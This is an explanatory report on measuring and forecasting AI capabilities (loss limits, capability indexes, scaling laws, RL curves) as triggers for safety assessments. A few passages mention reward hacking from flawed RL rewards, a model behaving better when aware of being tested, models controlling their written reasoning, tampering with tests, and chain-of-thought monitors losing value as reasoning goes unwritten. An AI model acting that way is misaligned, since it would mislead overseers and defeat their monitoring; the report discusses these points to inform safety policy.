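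In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. The table shows the loss levels Pachocki singles out. The third column gives the typical probability of the correct token at each loss L, calculated as e^−L on the assumption that the losses use natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki links to this level |
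|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive reasoning in writing |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| None yet | 0.68 to 0.7 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki proposes that developers not train models below an agreed loss until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses one.

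The next window is close. According to 机器之心, an unreleased OpenAI model had fallen to 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would fall to 0.70 about two and a half months later. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would shorten the time.

He accepts that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. So although a fall to 0.70 would be a good reason to test a model thoroughly, it wouldn't help a reviewer choose the tests.

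### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

Losses from different companies are hard to compare, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures showed. Even on the same text, two models may split words into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Suppose one model divides 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.90 per token, and another divides it into 300 tokens with a loss of 0.75. The total loss is 225 in both cases, so the models predict the text equally well, although the second model's loss per token looks much better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this problem. Converted to bits, the result is about 0.32 bits per byte for both models.

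Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test set and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The loss of 0.819 it reported for its MAI-2 Base model can therefore be compared directly with OpenAI's figures. Most developers don't have access to a rival's private test set, so a shared limit would need a new test set that none of them had trained on.

A second difficulty is that loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Pachocki values it because past improvements in loss brought new abilities, but he concedes that it leaves out advances made after pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning.

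Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so the floor is above zero. If it were 0.5, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss, while a smaller fall from 0.60 to 0.55 would remove half. OpenAI therefore expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Successive limits on loss would have to get closer together, but nobody knows by how much.

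### Kaplan's objections to a loss limit

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. For a sequence of models, the most serious is that loss doesn't capture gains from RL. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. If a developer does all its later training on one base model, a loss limit has nothing more to measure after the first run.

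Developers could also game it. Because the limit is a minimum loss, a developer would want its loss to look worse. 机器之心 lists several ways Kaplan thinks a developer could do this without weakening the final model. Developers normally shrink the weight updates towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change how they do this. They could also add other training objectives or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of this would cost them much, since customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a score on a capability index, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

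An agreed test set and a fixed measurement point would stop some of these tricks. These measures would help less if a developer moved ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, which Kaplan also considers possible.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier RL, which he thinks would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments (the tasks and graders a model trains on), and a flaw in even one reward can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers want.

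Kaplan argues that stronger base models are safer, citing a comparison of four Claude models that went through post-training together. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The scores improve with the size and strength of the base model. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of RL, so it is only indirect evidence about what a loss limit would do.

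Pachocki's side also has a good argument. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes chain-of-thought monitors less useful. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but he replies that the monitoring models can improve too. Better monitors may work for catching specific actions, such as tampering with a test, but they are less reassuring if the important reasoning never appears in writing.

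### Several measures together

Kaplan would combine loss with three other measures: a capability index taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans still are. Evaluators embedded in each company would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Faisal links this to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

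Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the argument over a "speed limit" suggests, since Pachocki also wants limits based on "other measurements". The practical question is whether loss alone should be enough to make a developer pause. Kaplan's examples are strong evidence against assuming a model is safe just because its loss is above the limit. They are weaker evidence against pausing when loss falls below the limit, because Kaplan agrees that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do.

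Outside researchers mostly welcomed the disclosures. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and for setting limits in many possible agreements, and urged other companies to publish their own figures. 机器之心 reports that the AI researcher Elvis Saravia also welcomed Anthropic's figures and made the same point as Kaplan about RL. But the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might partly be a measurement artefact.

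METR has offered another explanation for why the loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend in 2026 while their capability scores didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a benchmark score may depend on thousands of tokens of work. If the hypothesis is right, the same difference in loss between two models could correspond to a small or a large difference in what they achieve on long tasks. METR presents the idea in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

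### How a capability index works

A capability index has to compare models that took different tests. A 2023 model might have scores only on benchmarks that every current model passes easily, and a current model might have scores only on ones that the older model would have failed completely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this with a method similar to item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each question together. Their formula is

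score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how steeply scores rise with ability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100% along an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

In a hypothetical case, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and each new model is 2 units more able than the one before:

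| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 1) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 3 | 88% | 12% |
| Newer | 5 | 98% | 50% |
| Newest | 7 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easy benchmark barely distinguishes the two later models, but the hard one does. Testers can also use the formula to calculate a model's ability from its score. If the newest model were tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 88%, its ability would be 7, and testers could compare it with an older model tested only on the easy one.

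Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so they fixed both using one benchmark, WinoGrande. Epoch AI uses a more readable scale for its public index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

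Ho and colleagues' original values for those two models were 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit is about 24 points. A gain of 4 points, the trigger in the earlier example, is about 0.17 original units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that would raise a score of 50% to only 54%. Testers can't reliably measure such a small gain with one benchmark, but they may be able to with dozens.

Saturated benchmarks make this harder. In the hypothetical case, a scoring error of one percentage point changes the estimated ability by about 0.04 when the true score is 50%, but by almost 0.6 when it is 98%. New, harder benchmarks help, although Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard the newest ones are, because few models have scored well on them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most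 relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The remaining uncertainty can be larger than the trigger. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A developer with a similar margin of error couldn't tell whether its next model had gained 1 point or 6. Running the same benchmarks on both models in the same way would reduce the error in the difference, even if each score remained uncertain.

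### Looking for jumps in Anthropic's index

Anthropic built its own version of the index for its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

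The company uses the index partly to check whether progress is speeding up. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6. A later model's departure from the trend is

departure = score − (a + 13.6t)

where t is the time in years, a is the line's value at t = 0, and 13.6 is the usual gain in points per year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, which is within the error bars and equals about four weeks of progress. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced nine days earlier, was about 5.8 points above it, or five months ahead.

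The size of that departure is easier to defend than the new rate of progress. The Mythos Preview system card estimates the rate using two alternative break points. It rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend breaks at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it breaks at Opus 4.6. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the higher figure depends heavily on release dates. If Mythos Preview had arrived a month later, the estimated rate would have been about a third lower.

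dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores to see how much the choice of models mattered. METR's trend line rises by 29 points a year. The picture changes if one includes only public models, only Opus models or only the largest model available at each date. The blogger expected a substantial jump with Mythos followed by a moderate acceleration, and found that this fitted the data quite well, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump could come from one unusually large pretraining run, whereas a lasting acceleration might mean that AI is speeding up its own development. With so few models, the data can't cleanly separate the two.

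Leaving out internal models can hide a jump entirely. 机器之心 reports that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model in November 2026, scored 179.4, and that its strongest internal model scored 186.3. The 6.9-point gap is about half a year of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year.

Looking for departures from the trend line can't replace comparing each model with the last fully assessed one. A sequence of models that stays exactly on the line still gains 13.6 points a year, more than three times the 4-point trigger.

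### Are all points equal?

These comparisons treat a gain of 4 points as the same amount of progress wherever it occurs on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability justifies this. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature at 10 degrees as at 30, but there is no similar reason to think a model gains as much ability between 140 and 144 as between 176 and 180.

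The equal steps in the index come from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assume. With their curve and a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark adds 2.0 units, and a rise from 88% to 98% adds 1.9. If they had used the cumulative normal curve, another common choice, the second rise would add only three quarters as much as the first. Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well.

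He considers this a fairly minor problem in practice. Index scores correlate at about 0.97 with the simple ranking of models, so another curve would leave the broad picture much the same. He worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models, because their designers choose questions that separate current models. If new benchmarks covered wider and wider ranges of ability, real acceleration could look like steady progress. The method can correct for this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope.

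Lewis therefore suspects that the acceleration in 2024 might partly be an artefact shared by the index and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete. The objection also applies to loss, which he compares to reaction time in people, because reaction time is related to intelligence but isn't proportional to it.

A reviewer can still use an index to rank models. If version 4 scores well above version 1, it is probably more capable, and that is enough to justify another assessment. The exact gain that triggers one is a convention about how often to test. A developer should adjust this trigger based on what its full assessments find. If one reveals a serious new ability after a gain of only 4 points, the trigger was too high. The developer should also recalculate both models' scores together whenever it changes the benchmarks, because the scale can move. GPT-5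 scored about 2.7 before Epoch AI adopted its present scale and 150 afterwards, though the model had not changed.

### Dangerous gains that an average can hide

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models work with images. Google's Gemini models did the opposite, and a reviewer who saw only the overall scores would have missed both patterns.

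Suppose an index combines 20 benchmarks with similar slopes, and the model scores near the middle of each. After a fine-tune, its ability is unchanged on 19 of them and rises by the equivalent of 20 index points on the last, which tests hacking. The index rises by only about 1 point, so a rule that requires a new assessment after a 4-point rise isn't triggered.

The choice of benchmarks can also affect the trend. Epoch AI found no acceleration in one of its four measures, WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL works well. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change. Still, an index made mostly of mathematics and code could rise quickly while other abilities improved slowly, or fail to rise when a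 dangerous ability improved quickly.

Harm can also jump when the underlying ability rises smoothly. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that Mythos stood out in cybersecurity because it could combine several vulnerabilities into one working attack, where earlier models found them one at a time. If an attack takes five steps and a model's success rate on each rises from 60% to 85%, its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 8% to 44%. Patel thinks this explains the change better than an off-trend rise in intelligence. Anthropic's index suggests there was an off-trend rise too, but a reviewer couldn't have known from 5.8 points on a general scale to look at hacking in particular.

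The formula behind the index offers a partial remedy. For each hazardous field, testers can calculate the difference between the actual score and the predicted one:

residual = actual score − σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

If a model's index score predicts 30% on a hacking benchmark but the model scores 60%, the 30-percentage-point gap should prompt a closer look, even if the index has hardly moved. These predictions are most reliable for benchmarks with scores from many models. In Ho and colleagues' data, they explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Developers run laboratory studies with human participants on far fewer models, so reviewers have to compare those results directly.

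## Can capabilities be forecast from small runs and early checkpoints?

Developers can forecast the pretraining loss of a large run quite accurately from small ones, and average benchmark scores fairly well. They are much worse at forecasting when a particular ability, such as writing a working cyberattack, will appear. In most forecasts, the developer first predicts the loss from the size of the planned run, then predicts the model's abilities from that loss.

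### From small runs to the loss of a large one

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into it. The most common one, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data. To fit the law, a developer trains many small models with different values of N and D, then finds the values of the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) that best reproduce their losses. The developer then puts the N and D of the planned run into the formula to predict its loss.

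Suppose a developer's small runs give E = 1.7, A = 126, B = 309 and a = b = 0.3 (figures invented to keep the arithmetic simple).

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^8 | 2 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 2.70 |
| Medium | 10^9 | 2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.20 |
| Larger | 10^10 | 2 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.95 |
| Planned | 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.83 (forecast) |

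Each run uses a hundred times the compute of the one above it, and each time the part of the loss above the floor halves, from 1.00 to 0.50 to 0.25. Halving it again gives about 0.13, so the forecast loss is 1.83. All these runs use 20 tokens per parameter. To separate the effect of parameters from that of data, the developer would also need runs with a different ratio.

Small errors grow as the forecast reaches further. If the developer tuned the medium run badly and its loss came out at 2.22 instead of 2.20, a curve through the three finished runs would put the planned run at 1.80 and the floor at 1.60 instead of 1.70. An error of 0.03 may sound trivial, but it is about the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which scored 10 points apart on Anthropic's index. (OpenAI measured those losses on its own text, so the comparison is only rough.)

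Bad tuning is the usual reason small runs mislead. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could not fit a usable law. With 64 they could see the law but not fit it precisely, and with 256 it predicted the larger model's loss accurately. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. About 8% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

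The test model was about eight times as large as the largest model used in the fit, or roughly 60 times the compute if data grows in proportion to size. The method became unreliable at larger scales than this. Laws that the researchers fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because each sample gave a different floor, the value at which the curve levels off. The researchers recommend using small runs to compare designs and advise against simply extending the curve.

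Researchers have also drawn a wrong conclusion from a curve that fit their data well. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had been training early language models on too little text.

Loss forecasting is nonetheless routine. Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and loss on held-out text has long been OpenAI's main measure of pretraining progress. But a scaling law applies only to the training recipe it was fitted to. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. A law fitted to the older recipe could have predicted the effect of the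 extra compute but not of the research.

A law of this kind is even less useful once a developer starts improving an existing model. If the developer in the example continues pretraining its large model on 25% more tokens, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by only about 0.004. If those tokens were mostly exploit code or virology papers, the model could gain new skills in hacking or biology that the predicted loss would not reveal.

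### Why scores can rise suddenly

Loss usually falls smoothly as developers scale up training, but the score on a particular test can stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise steeply, which researchers call emergence. One cause is that some tasks, such as multi-step cyberattacks, require the model to get every step right. The table shows the effect for a ten-step task, assuming success on each step is independent of the others.

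| Success rate on each step | Average steps correct out of ten | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

A tester who gave credit for each correct step would see steady improvement from the first row to the last, but one who marked only the final result would see almost nothing until the model was getting 70% of steps right, and then a rapid rise. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this explains many apparent jumps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that a jump under one way of grading can be smooth under another.

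Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in a similar way. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 20% and a wrong one 25%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. If the tester counts only the top choice, both models score zero on that question, even though the larger one is better at predicting the correct answer.

Finer marking makes forecasting easier, but the jump is still real. An attacker who needs ten steps to work gains little from a model that reliably completes nine, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for safety. A tester can forecast the success rate on each step and then calculate the chance of completing the whole task, but this magnifies any error in the per-step forecasts. If the forecast for each step is 90%, give or take 2 points, the forecast for a ten-step task runs from 28% to 43%. The calculation also assumes that one mistake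 ruins the attempt. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better than the table suggests, and that ability may improve between versions.

The way answers are scored can't explain every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work showing that some tasks still have abrupt gains when researchers change the metric. Frequent testing doesn't guarantee a warning either. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the important results arrived.

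### From loss or compute to test scores

The best-known early success is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The company forecast the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is smoother than the pass rate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, note that OpenAI also saw larger models do worse on some individual problems, even though the average improved steadily.

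That success depended partly on the choice of test. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had related test performance to loss with a simple curve. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved predictably. On the others, improvements in loss came with falling scores, scores that rose and then fell, jumps, or no clear pattern. The result could also depend on details of the set-up. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another that gave models a different number of answer choices. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could reverse which of two training datasets appeared better for a task.

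The 39% is not a general success rate for forecasting, because the data came from two research projects and some of the irregular tasks may have looked irregular only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared once the range was wider. Still, a reviewer can't know beforehand whether a new test of hacking or biology will be among the predictable 39%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) among the studies that found forecasts of test scores to be much noisier than forecasts of loss.

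Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got better results by leaving out loss altogether. They fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the test score after correcting for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 20%, so that −ln Q is 1.61, and every tenfold increase in compute halves this figure. The scores of the next three models would then be 45%, 67% and 82%. The curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, so it can describe a fairly sharp rise without assuming a break.

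The Apple team fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 points over 12 benchmarks and was largest on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, at 5.6 points. The team also tested two-step forecasts, which predict the loss and then use it to predict the score. These had about three times the error, because mistakes in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score.

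These results are good, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The largest model in the study used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/250 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The researchers kept the recipe and the mix of training data fixed. They used only scores at least 5 points above chance, so the method can't forecast an ability that none of the small models shows. When they trained on general web text alone, their models did no better than chance on mathematics and code. They also excluded continued pretraining and post-training, which make up most of the later runs in a sequence.

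### Looking beyond the average loss

A loss figure is an average over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with the ability being forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts test scores from the losses on individual tokens instead of the average. Over 66 tasks, its accuracy predictions were 44% better than those from the usual S-shaped curves fitted to average loss. The paper also confirms that average scores over many tasks follow smooth curves, while scores on single tasks may rise, level off or decline.

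Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) take the idea further in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a model an expert's written solution to a problem and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still predict the crucial steps well. They calculate 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five, with extra weight on rare tokens or on places where the model's predictions are uncertain. They then combine the measures that best predict scores on tests they already have.

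The test covered 18 reasoning models from six families, with benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. On benchmarks left out of the fitting, the combined measure ranked the models with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation for loss on ordinary web text was 0.36. No single measure worked well on every benchmark, and the best one chosen without seeing the target benchmarks reached 0.54.

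Lourie, Cho and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, but that evidence is for base models trained on the same data. Patel and colleagues compared models with different data and different post-training, so the poor result for loss does not necessarily contradict the earlier evidence. Their comparison is closer to what a reviewer faces when a developer changes its data from one generation to the next.

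The expert-solution method could be especially useful for dangerous abilities that are expensive to test. A tester could run a written laboratory protocol through a model without anyone carrying it out. This use is speculative, because the published tests cover only academic questions and programming contests. A model that recognises the next step of a protocol may also be unable to help a novice through it. Evaluators would need to store the hazardous protocols securely.

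### Forecasting across companies and over time

An outside forecaster rarely knows how much compute or data a developer used. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use the published scores of existing models instead of a series of specially trained ones. They used principal component analysis to find a single combination of benchmark scores, much like a capability index, that explained about 80% of the variation between models. A forecaster can fit an S-shaped curve relating this combination to scores on a harder test, then predict how a model will do on that test from its other scores. The method can't forecast a new model family until someone has tested a model from it.

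Pimpale and colleagues avoided this by forecasting the best score that any model would have reached by a given date. They compared six methods on 38 models, repeatedly fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others used an intermediate step, either Ruan and colleagues' general measure or Elo ratings, which come from users choosing between two models' answers. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

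| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general measure | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both methods with an intermediate step, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be a year or more ahead.

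The researchers then used Elo ratings, which were available for almost all leading models, to forecast how well AI agents would do in January 2026. For SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, they predicted 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best publicly known set-ups. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they predicted 55% and 66%. The set-up mattered more than the forecasting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. A forecast for a dangerous ability therefore has to specify how much effort testers or attackers will put into the set-up.

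The researchers also warned that progress might be faster than forecast because they had fitted the method mainly to models from before the rise of reasoning training. They were least certain about RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on AI research tasks. They expected agents to match the experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is too wide for a developer to use in scheduling a safety review.

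### Testing checkpoints during a run

Once a run is under way, the developer can test the model itself instead of relying on smaller ones. Loss is available almost continuously. Automated benchmarks take more work, but research teams routinely run them at many checkpoints. For example, Lourie, Hu and Cho studied a set of small models with checkpoints every 5,000 training steps up to 40,000. Studies with human participants are too slow to repeat that often.

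METR's template for the EU's Code of Practice includes lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute. In a run of 10^26 FLOP with no change in algorithms, the last tests might come at 2.5 × 10^25, 5 × 10^25 and 10^26. This spacing is sensible if ability grows with the logarithm of compute, but it leaves half of the run, perhaps weeks of training, between the last two tests. A developer worried about a sudden rise in ability could add a test three quarters of the way through with little extra work.

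Early checkpoints give few clues about hard tasks, because a tester has no trend to extend if every checkpoint scores zero. Patel and colleagues found that their expert-solution measures still improved smoothly during training, and used them to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. With that range, a tester could forecast final accuracy after about 6% of a run, early enough for the developer to prepare safeguards or change its plans.

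A checkpoint from the middle of a run also looks weaker than a finished model trained with the same compute, because it hasn't been through the final phase, in which developers reduce the learning rate. In experiments by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, including this phase in the small runs cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%. Testers can make a fairer comparison by copying the checkpoint and training the copy briefly with a falling learning rate while the main run continues.

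The copy would still be only a base model. It may ramble, ignore the question or fail to use the tools it needs, and nobody has trained it to reason at length. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart, so a test of the base model could greatly understate what the finished model can do. A brief fine-tune on instructions and worked solutions would narrow the gap, but the test would still give only a minimum estimate, since a full RL run could add much more.

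### How far to trust a forecast

A reviewer can put considerable trust in a well-tested loss forecast for a new pretraining run with a familiar recipe. If the final loss is well below the forecast, the developer has probably changed its data or found a better algorithm, and either would be a reason to test the model more thoroughly.

Forecasts of average scores are accurate enough for planning, such as deciding when to book outside experts or set aside time for a full assessment. But the 2-point errors come from models of one family, trained on fixed data, and forecasts of leading models from different companies were off by 8 points or more.

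Forecasts are least trustworthy for specific dangerous abilities, which are what reviewers most need to forecast. Pachocki concedes that even at OpenAI it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, goes further and says that nobody on Earth had predicted it. No method can forecast scores on a test that has not been written, and Pachocki thinks OpenAI may not yet be testing for the abilities that will come next.

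A reassuring forecast leaves more risk than it seems to. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will fall 15 points short of a threshold, and its forecasts typically miss by 8.2 points, the best figure Pimpale and colleagues achieved. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model has about a 3% chance of reaching the threshold. Across ten such tests for different dangers, with independent errors, the chance that it reaches at least one threshold is 29%. A developer can reasonably use a forecast to move an assessment earlier, but it would be unwise to cancel one because the forecast looked safe.

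## Can the effect of later fine-tuning be forecast?

A model that is below a capability threshold may still undergo months of further training. To estimate the effect of that training, a developer can extrapolate the performance curve of an RL run, fine-tune a weaker model to see how close an ability is, or train a copy of the model to maximize the dangerous capability and test the result. Extrapolation works well for a stable run on familiar tasks. Fine-tuning a weaker model gives only short notice of a new ability. Training a copy for the worst case gives the most direct answer, but only for the training methods the testers try.

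### Extending the curve of an RL run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) to find out whether RL is as predictable as pretraining. They fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the rate before RL. A is the ceiling the success rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

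In the main test, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the erratic first 1,500, gave an accuracy ceiling of 64.5%, compared with 65.5% for a curve fitted to the whole run. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so the researchers suggest an error margin of 2 points. For a much larger model, a forecast from the first 16,000 hours still held at 45,000.

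The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the formula. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when the team fitted it to the same data, and 74% when they left out the first 5,000 hours.

The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%, an increase of more than four times the error margin. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. The team's original method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, by which time the software was cutting off more than a tenth of the answers for being too long. A reviewer who receives such a forecast therefore needs to know whether the developer will keep the same settings.

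### When two curves fit equally well

Many RL runs stop long before they reach a ceiling. For these runs, a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points fits about as well. The table compares the two formulas for a hypothetical run with R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 10,000 and B = 1.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-shaped curve | Equal gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
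| 5,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 40,000 | 52% | 53% |
| 80,000 | 56% | 60% |
| 160,000 | 58% | 67% |

A developer with data up to 20,000 GPU-hours couldn't tell which formula was right. At 160,000 hours the forecasts are 9 points apart.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, met this problem in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one copy with RL on mathematics and another with RL on mathematics and code, fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the equal-gain forecast and the mixed run levelled off in line with the S-shaped curve, though nothing in the first 200 steps had clearly separated the two.

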